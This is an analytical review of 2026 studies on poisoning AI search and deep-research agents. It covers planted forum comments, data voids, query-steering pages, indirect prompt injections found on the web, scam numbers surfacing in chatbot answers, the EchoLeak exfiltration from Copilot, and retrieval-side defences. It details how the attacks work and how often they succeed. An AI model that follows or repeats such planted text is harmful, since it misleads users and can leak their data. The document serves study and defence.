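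*Don't Measure Once* (2026) finds that the sources that AI search products cite change substantially from day to day, while a small number of websites receive most of the citations. The average Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally citations are spread across websites, is 0.715, on a scale where 0 means every website is cited equally often and values near 1 mean a few websites receive almost all the citations.

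### Forum pages that recur across questions

Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech team that studied deep-research agents, tested whether the same page comes back when people reword a question. They used 176 questions in 11 topics, including how to cancel Comcast's internet service, which antivirus program to buy, and where to eat Mexican food near Austin. GPT-5.1 produced most of the questions by rewording a few starting ones. The team chose topics where forum advice is common and manipulation could be harmful, so the questions do not represent web searches in general.

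Three open-source research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini. User-generated content, meaning pages that the public can write on, made up 17% of the URLs retrieved by Co-STORM, 19% for STORM and 23% for OmniThink. For each agent, more than half of the user-generated URLs were on Reddit. STORM retrieved about 28 distinct pages per question and OmniThink about six, so similar percentages can represent very different numbers of pages.

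The team's measure of recurrence is the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. For a page u and a set Q of n questions,

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / n.

A forum thread that an agent retrieves for 6 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.55. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1.

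Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if the agent retrieves it for at least two questions in a topic. STORM retrieved recurring user-generated pages in all 11 topics, and Co-STORM and OmniThink each did so in 10. STORM had 163 of these pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Two questions is a low threshold, particularly in the largest topic, which had 33. STORM's most frequently retrieved page appeared for 16 questions, and Co-STORM's appeared for 13. Every topic had 11, 22 or 33 questions, so both pages came from topics with at least 22 and appeared for at most 73% and 59% of the questions in their topics.

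When the same page recurs across searches, an attacker does not need to predict a query. A new document has to compete for a place in each search's results, but an established forum thread already ranks well for many searches on its subject. A comment added to the thread can reach the agent whenever the thread does, provided the comment barely affects the thread's ranking. How often the agent retrieves the comment then depends mainly on how often the thread recurs. The attacker only has to assume that future questions will bring up the same thread as past ones, without knowing how the agent writes queries or how the search engine ranks pages.

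Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of the 181 distinct recurring pages found for either agent (20%). All three agents used the same search engine, so the overlap could be smaller between agents that use different search engines.

### A simulated attack on recurring pages

In the attack experiment by Zhang and colleagues, software intercepted the search results on their way to the agent, without changing anything on the live web. If the results included a target page, the software added about 13 words to the page's short extract, promoting an invented product or business. Otherwise, the agent received nothing from the attacker.

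The table shows exposure, along with the share of exposed runs and the share of all runs in which the report named the promoted product or business.

| Agent | Pages altered per topic | Exposure | Named, if exposed | Named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | A whole forum section | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
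| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | A whole forum section | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | A whole forum section | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

With one altered page, 57% to 76% of runs were exposed. The promoted name appeared in 38% to 51% of the exposed runs, which is 22% to 37% of all runs. The paper's abstract presents 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's text, without specifying that the figure covers only exposed runs. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats the abstract's version.

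Even the overall rates may be too high, because they seem to leave out some questions. STORM's percentages fit 109 exposed runs out of 143, not out of 176. The 33 missing runs match the number of questions in two dietary supplement topics, where STORM never received the altered text. Counting them would lower STORM's exposure rate to about 62% and the share of reports naming the product to about 30%. The percentages for the other two agents do not fit 176 runs either.

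Some features of the experiment also favoured the attacker. The software always put the added words into the search extract, whereas a real search engine might choose a different part of the page. Zhang and colleagues picked the target pages by looking at the agents' earlier searches for the same topics, but the attacker they describe can only query the search engine and would have less information for choosing pages.

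A second test avoided the problem with extracts by giving the agents entire Reddit threads, with a longer promotional text at the end. The team altered three pages per topic, and the added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. Among exposed runs, Co-STORM named the promoted product 53% of the time, STORM 41% and OmniThink 30%. Across all runs, the figures were 19%, 31% and 18%. Co-STORM was exposed in 36% of runs, compared with 66% when the team altered three extracts. The drop may be because Co-STORM cuts the combined text of its sources to 1,000 words in each round, which can remove the end of a long thread.

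### Where the attack failed

The attack needs a page that outsiders can edit and that recurs in search results. For questions about weight-loss supplements, Co-STORM and OmniThink had no recurring user-generated pages, and STORM had only one. None of the agents received the altered text for these questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other sources, such as health authorities, dominate the results for this topic. At the other extreme, STORM had 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling a Comcast service. Customers often discuss this problem on forums, and the same threads can answer many versions of the question.

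Pages that recurred in earlier searches did not always lead to exposure. OmniThink had retrieved the video about vacuum cleaners for every question in its topic, yet the single-page attack results show no exposed runs for OmniThink on that topic. The paper does not explain the difference.

What the agents did with the text once they had received it also varied by topic. STORM named the invented company in every roadside assistance run where it received the text, but never named the invented coin in the equivalent cryptocurrency runs. The team suggests that an unfamiliar roadside service fits naturally into a list of alternatives, while an unknown cryptocurrency arouses more suspicion. Each result comes from a small number of runs, so differences between individual topics are uncertain.

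A separate test used 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements, after forum moderators reported real attempts at manipulation. Co-STORM received the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and mentioned an invented compound in 10% of its reports. When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, so the lower overall success rate came almost entirely from receiving the text less often. The questions varied much more than the rewordings in the main experiment. How often a page recurs across rewordings of one question therefore probably overstates how often it would come up for everyone interested in the subject.

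Zhang and colleagues also did not test what would happen to the comment after the attacker posted it. Moderators might remove it before a search engine indexed it, or the page might lose its rank. The changes in citations that Chen and Koudas observed suggest that pages commonly lose rank.

### The gap between Gemini and OpenAI

Zhang and colleagues also asked two commercial research agents the 176 questions, without attacking the agents. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). In every topic, Gemini cited at least one such page repeatedly. It cited one video about cancelling a Comcast service for 19 questions.

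Both services hide the pages they retrieve but do not cite, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's agent is thirty times safer. The agent may seldom retrieve forum pages, or it may read them and cite something else. Chen and Koudas could see both the pages GPT-5.4 nano consulted and the pages it cited, and found that it often consulted Reddit threads but rarely cited them. The odds that it would cite a Reddit thread were 0.3 times those for other pages at the same position in the results. OpenAI's research agent runs on a different model, so this finding makes it plausible that the agent reads forum pages without citing them, but does not show how much of the gap this explains.

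The same study suggests that the results from the open-source agents may not apply to commercial ones. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages GPT-5.4 nano retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the model's queries. For a Gemini model, 93% of the cited pages were missing, even though that model uses Google Search. Pages that recur in ordinary Google results therefore may not recur in these products. The websites were easier to predict than the pages, since about half of GPT-5.4 nano's pages came from sites that appeared in Google's top 50.

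### Follow-up queries prompted by planted pages

An agent's later queries depend partly on what it has already read, so a planted page can influence them. *FORGE* (2026) describes an attack in which the first documents an agent retrieves steer the sub-questions it investigates next. Searches on those sub-questions then return more of the attacker's material.

Luo and colleagues tested a version of this idea without instructions to the agent. They created a small collection of pages about invented products in 20 categories, such as portable power stations. One product in each category was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-best. The attacker's three pages presented an invented measurement as important for comparing products and reported that the third-best product did well on it.

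The attack works because the attacker helps to create the query. The first planted page only has to match a general question about the category. If the agent then searches for the invented measurement, the planted pages have almost no competition, because no honest page discusses it. The attacker has created a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable content.

The agent searched in three rounds, using Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3 as its language model. When each category had 18 ordinary pages, its follow-up queries included the invented measurement in 72% of runs, and the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16%. When the target category had only six ordinary pages, these figures were 88% and 28%. The product was never the top recommendation without planted pages. Three pages that simply called the product the best made it the top recommendation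 in 0% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 6% with six, because most of the other sources contradicted them.

Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen and DeepSeek with the larger set of ordinary pages, allowing one round of searching and no follow-up queries. The success rate fell from 12.5% (10 of 80 runs) to 6.2% (5 of 80), a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The share of reports that mentioned the invented measurement fell from 95% to 65%.

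The agent often found the attacker's pages about the measurement without a follow-up query. With the larger set of ordinary pages, it found the attacker's pages in the first round in 40% of runs and first read them through a follow-up query in 53%. With fewer ordinary pages, it found them in the first round in 82% of runs. Further searching may strengthen the attack, but introducing a new basis for comparison can work without it.

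The choice of language model made a large difference after retrieval. DeepSeek mentioned the measurement in every report but recommended the attacker's product in only 2.5% of runs with the larger set of pages and 7.5% with the smaller one. Qwen recommended it in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively, and Kimi did so in 30% with either set.

These findings are weak evidence about whether an attacker's pages would appear in searches of the real web. The agent read at least one of the attacker's pages in 99% to 100% of runs, but the collection had at most 360 ordinary pages, and a keyword search returned four results per query. A commercial search engine might never show the attacker's pages.

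### What studies hide by assuming placement

Some studies assume that the attacker's pages will appear in the search results. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) state this assumption openly in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* and call it placement success. They measured endorsement, meaning that the agent's answer recommends the attacker's chosen product or service. Their study covered 13 language models and 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

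The agents received stored Google results in which the researchers had replaced either the first result or the first three with planted pages. The software ensured that the first search in each task returned these altered results. The success rate across all attacks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the design guarantees that agents receive planted results, these figures estimate the chance of success after a planted page has been retrieved. Chen and colleagues say the figures do not directly predict attack rates on the live web.

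If exposure were 21.5%, as in the Cornell test with varied supplement questions, a conditional rate of 31.4% would give an overall rate of about 7%. Exposure could be much lower in the endorsement study because the attacker publishes new pages instead of adding text to pages that already rank well.

The assumption matters especially for attacks that need several pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks using planted sources that seemed independent and in agreement succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. If an attacker publishes three pages and each has an independent 30% chance of appearing in the results, all three would appear together less than 3% of the time. Weighting the measured success rates by the chance that one, two or three pages appear gives an overall success rate of about 30% instead of 77%.

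Chen and colleagues also found that moving the planted pages to the top, middle or bottom of the ten results made no significant difference for these attacks. That finding applies only to the order within the list. On the live web, an agent might see a page ranked tenth but not one ranked eleventh.

The set-up can also be misleading about models that search more. Searches unrelated to the attacker's chosen queries always returned clean results, so extra searches could dilute the planted evidence but never expose a model to it for the first time. On the live web, any extra search could retrieve a planted page. In the Cornell experiment, STORM retrieved the most pages per question and also had the highest exposure.

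## Experiments and incidents on live AI search

In 2026, two research teams tested whether newly planted pages would reach live AI products. They published invented claims on the public web, then asked commercial products about those claims. They judged success by the answers and the sources shown, so a page that a product retrieved but ignored counted as a failure.

Three claims about a real case of manipulation each need their own evidence: that an attacker posted a text, that an AI product retrieved it, and that someone was harmed by acting on the answer.

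### One planted page for each data void

In a data void, little reliable content exists, so a planted page has few legitimate pages to outrank. Golebiewski and boyd, who first described data voids in ordinary web search, identified five ways to exploit them. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, built harmless examples of all five and tested them on live AI search.

Researchers invented 56 claims and published one web page of 700 to 1,000 words about each. Every page contained made-up names and details so that they could recognise its content in an answer. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's search model Sonar Pro about each claim. They worded each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical way, which gave 504 answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the page, repeated its invented details without citing it, or merely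 listed it as a source.

The planted content appeared in 156 answers (31%), and 144 of these cited the page. The table breaks the results down by type of void, using the researchers' figures for individual pages.

| Type of void | How it arises | Example from the experiment | Pages | Pages that appeared at least once | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for an event before reliable reports exist | A safety reason for painting small aircraft red at an airshow | 10 | 8 | 49% |
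| New terms | Someone coins a term that nobody else has written about | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", spaces free of sensors and tracking | 11 | 8 | 33% |
| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term that people still search for | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, given a new meaning | 12 | 5 | 29% |
| Fragmented concepts | A second name for a familiar idea leads to different pages | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 12 | 8 | 27% |
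| Problematic queries | The question contains a loaded premise that reliable sources don't address | Governments using 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 11 | 4 | 19% |

Hosting explains part of the difference, because the pages on the least visible sites were spread unevenly across the five types. After adjusting for this and other factors, Guerra and colleagues found that only two types differed reliably from the average. Breaking news did better, perhaps because search engines favour recent pages, and problematic queries did worse, perhaps because loaded questions make the products more cautious. The experiment did not test either explanation.

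Pages of the same type also had very different results. A claim that green jackets at a summit in New Delhi were political branding appeared in all nine answers to questions about it. The claim about 5G towers appeared in none, although it was on the same kind of well-established site. After accounting for every factor they had varied, the researchers attributed about 37% of the remaining variation to differences between individual voids.

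### The importance of the host

The researchers used three kinds of hosting, which they called levels of visibility. The table shows how often the planted content appeared at each level.

| Visibility | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: a site over six years old that search engines already indexed | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium: a new site that the researchers submitted to Google | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
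| Low: a new site that they left for search engines to discover | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low-visibility pages were public for 25 days and never appeared in an answer, so publishing text online does not by itself expose an AI product to it. Excluding those pages raises the overall success rate to 42.3%. Of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility, 33 appeared in at least one answer.

The advantage of an established site over a new one came mostly from Gemini. ChatGPT used the medium-visibility pages slightly more often than the high-visibility ones. Google had indexed both groups within 48 hours, so indexing alone doesn't explain Gemini's preference. The established site also had links from other websites and a longer history, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Each claim appeared on only one kind of site, so differences between the claims may also have affected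 the comparison.

Page style mattered much less. Features such as statistics and inline citations, which laboratory studies had linked to greater visibility, made no detectable difference. The data rule out a doubling or halving of the odds of success, but a smaller effect is possible, particularly since only ten pages lacked these features.

### Warnings and the wording of the question

The 31% success rate includes some answers that might have made a reader doubt the planted content. Of the 149 answers that cited or used that content, 40 (26.8%) contained a warning or some expression of doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all the answers in the experiment, passed the content on without one.

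Warnings appeared in 41% of the relevant answers to sceptical questions, compared with 25% for excited questions and 16% for neutral ones. The content itself appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

The main limitation is that all the questions used the attacker's terms. Guerra and colleagues assume the attacker has already reached the user by some other route, which they call priming. In their example, someone on a parents' forum praises an invented supplement called Ulvexa and urges others to look it up. The attack then applies to a parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe for children, but not to one who asks which supplements are safe for children.

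The 42.3% is therefore the chance of success after someone has asked the right question. If one in a hundred people interested in children's supplements had heard the invented name and asked about it, the attack would reach fewer than one in two hundred of all those interested. Adding more of the planted page's vocabulary to the neutral questions raised the success rate on all three products, for example from 16 to 22 of the 56 pages on ChatGPT.

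Other attacks do not need this preparation. Zhang and colleagues simulated a forum attack that starts from ordinary questions. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with invented products, the agent picked up the attacker's term from a planted page, not from the user.

The experiment used one page for each void, so several pages that supported one another might do better. It also tested products from early 2026, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, so the exact rates may not apply to later versions.

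### An invented concept on sites that AI search already cites

An attacker without a well-established site may be able to post on someone else's. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University tested this on ten AI search products in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Four of the products were built mainly for the English-language web and six for the Chinese-language web. The researchers first asked each product 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited websites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant.

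On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a product's ten most-cited sites. The cited pages did not necessarily come from ordinary users, since YouTube, for example, carries videos from broadcasters as well as from anyone with an account. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and met only low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

In April 2026 they published articles on three topics across nine platforms that the AI products often cited. The topics were a made-up concept, an opinion in an existing debate about technology, and a made-up product. Every day for a week, they asked each AI product five questions about each topic. The table shows the results.

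| Topic | Products that cited an article | Share of all answers with a citation | Share with a citation, from the first citation onwards | Share repeating a distinctive detail, from the first citation onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | about 37% | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns cover only AI products that cited an article on the topic, starting from the day of the first citation. They show how a product behaves once it has found the material, so the figures are much higher than an attacker's overall chance of success. The middle column divides the citations by the 350 answers planned for each topic. About 4% of those answers are missing, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

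All four English-language products (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) cited the invented concept within the week. DeepSeek cited none of the articles. Alibaba's Qwen cited the articles on the other two topics but not those on the invented concept.

The opinion probably did badly because it competed with existing pages. Competition can't fully explain the result for the invented product, since nobody had written about that either, but the questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, which would bring in pages about real products. Liu and colleagues note that the topics differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

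An answer could also cite an article without repeating its claims. After Perplexity first cited an article on the invented concept, it cited one in 37% of its answers, but none of those answers contained any of the distinctive details the researchers had planted.

A larger follow-up suggests that the first concept was not a lucky choice. The researchers invented ten more topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten topics affected at least one AI product's answers, and on average about five of the ten products cited the posts on a given topic. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The topics had not appeared on the web before, so the results are weak evidence about subjects that many honest pages already cover.

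### Speed, persistence and the number of posts

Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited the invented concept from the new articles on the first day. Citations in ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly, between the third and fifth days.

After 11 days, the researchers deleted all the articles. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept when the test ended four days later. Likely reasons include stored copies and slow updates to search indexes. AI answers may therefore keep citing a planted post for a while after a moderator removes it.

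Liu and colleagues also compared hosts. For each of five obscure travel topics, they put one article on a site that AI products often cited and a matching article on a site that the products rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited site always appeared first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before one appeared, and a blog the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. This agrees with the failure of the low-visibility pages in the Abu Dhabi experiment.

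Posting more articles on a frequently cited site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 articles received 128. The researchers used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so some of the increase may come from differences between the topics.

A less controlled experiment had produced a similar result two years earlier. Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and posted two fake research papers about it, one of which stated that it was made up. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity were describing the disease as real within weeks, by mid-April 2024. Training a new model usually takes longer, so the products probably found the papers through web search. Smithsonian Magazine reported that some scientists also cited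 the papers, though they could have made that mistake without using a chatbot.

### How much planted text exists

Companies already sell the kind of placement that these experiments tested. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising services to make clients more visible in AI answers, and paid one $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

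In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured a narrower kind of planted text: instructions aimed at AI models. With a fourth researcher, they searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude pages that only discuss prompt injection. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

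Most of these instructions came from the people who ran the site. The table shows who introduced them.

| Who introduced the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of hosted material, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users posting comments and similar content | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Comments, which the simulated forum attack relies on, contained instructions on only 127 pages. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text would not see these instructions.

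Many of the instructions also aim to disrupt or detect AI systems rather than deceive their users. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues combined the Common Crawl results with instructions from two other sources, for a total of 15,387. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to identify automated visitors. Roughly 1,500, or a tenth, were meant to manipulate someone's reputation.

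These counts are probably too low, because a search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently. They also leave out planted claims that contain no instructions, such as a false recommendation or the articles in the two live experiments, so finding few injected instructions is not evidence that planted claims are equally rare.

The counts also don't show that any AI product retrieved the pages. The researchers tested the effect of the instructions by giving pages that contained them directly to 13 models and asking for a summary. When the models received plain text, the instructions worked in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models were the most susceptible. When the models received a version that preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

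Zhang and colleagues report that several online communities, including a section of Reddit devoted to medical supplements, changed their moderation after finding posts meant to influence AI answers. The communities came forward after an early version of the team's paper became public, which may have made moderators more alert to such posts. Their reports are evidence that people write text for this purpose, but moderators can't see whether an AI agent has retrieved a post.

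### Fake shops and support numbers

Several reports from 2026 show scam material appearing in the answers of AI products. Most come from companies that sell protection against online threats or check for scams. These companies benefit when the danger looks large, but they are also among the few that test for these scams regularly.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports the most detailed figures, from a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy the products of about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops or sellers of knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands fared worst, possibly because fewer honest pages answer questions about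 them.

Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers too, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). Landymore adds that some copied the websites of well-known defunct brands to steal shoppers' bank details. A defunct brand leaves something close to a data void, because people still search for its name but its official site is gone.

These findings show that the products retrieved harmful pages, but not that anyone designed those pages to attract an AI agent. A fake shop also needs to rank well in ordinary search, so a chatbot may be passing on a fraud aimed at people. Text can also mislead a chatbot when nobody meant to deceive anyone. Google's AI-generated search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, a suggestion that Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

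Fake phone numbers are a clearer sign of deliberate planting. Gizmodo describes a report by Aurascape, an AI security company, on scammers who planted fake customer service numbers across the web. The numbers then appeared in answers from Perplexity and in Google's AI summaries. Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade* mentions an internal test in which ChatGPT gave out fraudulent airline numbers during a winter storm that led to more than 5,000 US flight cancellations. The fraudulent numbers reached the answer even though airlines have real support numbers.

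*Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, September 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google AI were directing consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. Because the report concerns real customers, it is closer to evidence of harm than results from test questions are. Measuring the harm would also require knowing how many people called a number they got from a chatbot and how much they lost.

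### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. The attack used private mail rather than the public web. An outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, the instructions could make it send confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

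The EchoLeak attack therefore depended on the planted text being retrieved as well as delivered. Aim Security demonstrated the attack on a real product, from the planted text to the leak. This is evidence that planted text could cause serious harm in a deployed assistant, although Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers.

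## Tests of defences that look for abnormal documents

An attack on the retrieval step can leave signs in the planted document. Its text may be gibberish, its similarity to a query may depend on a few words, or its embedding may be close to those of unusually many queries. A defence can look for one of these signs and remove the document or rank it lower before the language model reads it. Such a defence is useful only if it keeps most legitimate documents and still works against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and adjusts to it.

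### How surprising the text is

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. A string of unrelated words has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can discard every text whose perplexity exceeds a set limit.

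Looking for abnormal documents works best against the gibberish that full-access attacks produce. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Clean documents averaged 143. On Natural Questions, documents containing words optimised against the embedding model averaged 989 for Contriever and 5,726 for ANCE. For multilingual E5 they averaged 113, less than clean text, although that attack reached the results for only 18% of queries. Readable attack documents also averaged less than clean text, at 119 for those with a copy of the query and 74 for those that a language model had rewritten to get them retrieved.

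Chang and colleagues also used GPT-2, on 100 planted and 100 clean documents from the financial collection FiQA. The planted documents averaged 154.1 and the clean ones 46.6. Pathmanathan and colleagues give a clean average about three times as high for the same collection, so a limit that suits one sample may be wrong for another.

When Chang and colleagues adapted their texts to the filter, the texts' average perplexity fell to 14.4, far below that of clean documents. They state that the change does not affect retrieval, but they report only perplexity for this test. A filter that also rejected unusually predictable text might catch these documents, but Chang and colleagues did not test one.

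Fluent attacks can defeat the filter without being adapted to it. In their study of deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues took 300 extracts from real forum posts and similar pages with promotional text added, and compared them with 300 unaltered extracts of similar length. The altered extracts were less surprising than the unaltered ones on all three measures. The detection scores were 0.675 for perplexity, 0.650 for Binoculars (a detector of machine-written text) and 0.615 for a measure based on how highly the model ranks each word.

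A score of 0.675 means that the altered extract had lower perplexity than the clean one in 67.5% of pairs. A filter that discards the extract with higher perplexity would therefore discard the clean one in about two thirds of pairs. Reversing the filter would help only a little, since it would still be wrong in about a third of pairs and would discard many well-written honest posts.

A language model could instead read each extract and judge whether it looks manipulated. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would require but did not measure its accuracy. Screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of calls the research agents make, and screening every retrieved page would add 33% to 61%.

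They also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. The average similarity between reports that named the attacker's product and the clean report on the same question was 0.86 to 0.89. Between clean reports on differently worded questions about the same topic, it was only 0.72 to 0.80. A similarity check would therefore miss the attack, although two clean reports on the same question would have made a fairer comparison.

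### Rewording the query and masking random words

If a planted document matches one exact wording of a question, searching with a paraphrase might not retrieve it. Chang and colleagues had a small model write five paraphrases of each query and tested their optimised prefixes against these paraphrases. On eight of the eleven collections, the planted document still ranked in the top five more than 90% of the time.

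The rate fell sharply only on TREC-COVID, to about 44% from 88% in the main experiment. Planted items face strong competition from legitimate documents in that collection, so a small loss of similarity probably pushes many of them below the threshold. The paper also names MS MARCO as a collection where the rate fell further, but the drop there was only from 69.8% to 67.9%.

When the attacker anticipated the paraphrasing, the attack's success rate recovered on every collection. On MS MARCO it rose to 79.1%, higher than with no defence. Paraphrasing is a weak defence because the better an embedding model captures meaning, the less rewording changes a planted document's score. Chang and colleagues do not report how paraphrasing affects the retrieval of legitimate documents.

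A defence can paraphrase the documents instead of the query, which changes the attacker's words. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the retriever. The paraphrasing worked against optimised gibberish but failed against copied queries and fluent rewrites, which keep their meaning when reworded.

Token masking replaces some of a document's tokens with a blank marker before the system computes its embedding. Chang and colleagues masked ten random tokens in each planted document on FiQA, and every document still reached the top five. If ten of a document's 100 tokens make it rank highly, masking ten tokens at random removes only one of those on average.

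Random masking failed even against attackers who had not adapted to it. Masking exactly the tokens that the attack had added reduced retrieval of the attack documents, but a real defender would not know which tokens those were, and many of them were common words. Chang and colleagues did not test masking against an adaptive attacker.

### RAGPart

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that examine how a document's parts contribute to its score. RAGPart is based on the observation that a fragment of a legitimate document usually has an embedding similar to the whole document's. Some embedding models are trained to have this property, and others have it without that training. Text added to make a document retrievable may affect only part of the document.

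RAGPart works as follows:

1. It splits every document into fragments, for example five, and computes an embedding for each.
2. It forms every possible group of three fragments and averages the embeddings in each group. Five fragments give ten groups, so each document now has ten embeddings.
3. It runs ten searches, each using one of these embeddings per document.
4. It passes on the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

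Suppose one altered fragment has a dot product of 0.9 with the query and the document's other four fragments each have 0.1. Averaging embeddings also averages their dot products, so a group of three fragments scores 0.37 if it includes the altered one and 0.1 if it doesn't. An unaltered document whose fragments all score 0.5 always gets 0.5, so it outranks the altered document in every search.

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared RAGPart, which averages the embeddings of separate fragments, with a version that joins the text of three fragments and then computes one embedding. RAGPart protected better but retrieved relevant documents for fewer queries. On FiQA, averaged over four embedding models and four attacks, exposure was 65% with no defence, 40% with the joined text and 3% with RAGPart. Without an attack, the share of queries that returned a relevant document was 59%, 51% and 39% respectively.

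A counting argument supports the design. If two of the five fragments are altered, nine of the ten groups contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. If a group misleads the search only when it contains both, most searches remain sound. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume this condition rather than prove it. They also acknowledge that the usual guarantee for majority voting covers choosing a single winner, whereas a retrieval step returns several documents.

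### RAGMask

RAGMask is designed to find the words that Chang and colleagues' random masking usually missed. It retrieves more documents than the model will be given, then masks one short stretch of each document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then scores the shortened documents again and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model.

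If masking one phrase lowers a document's score from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, the phrase is suspicious because so much of the score depends on it. A legitimate document may also get much of its score from one sentence that answers the question, and RAGMask can delete that sentence too.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Natural Questions and FiQA. For each query, they picked three random, irrelevant documents and altered them with one of four attacks. Two optimised words with full access to the model, one copied the query, and one used a language model to rewrite the document. Exposure in the table is the average over the four attacks. Honest retrieval is the share of queries that returned at least one relevant document without an attack.

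| Collection and model | Exposure, no defence | Exposure, RAGPart | Exposure, RAGMask | Honest retrieval, no defence | Honest retrieval, RAGPart | Honest retrieval, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 85% | 3% | 7% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
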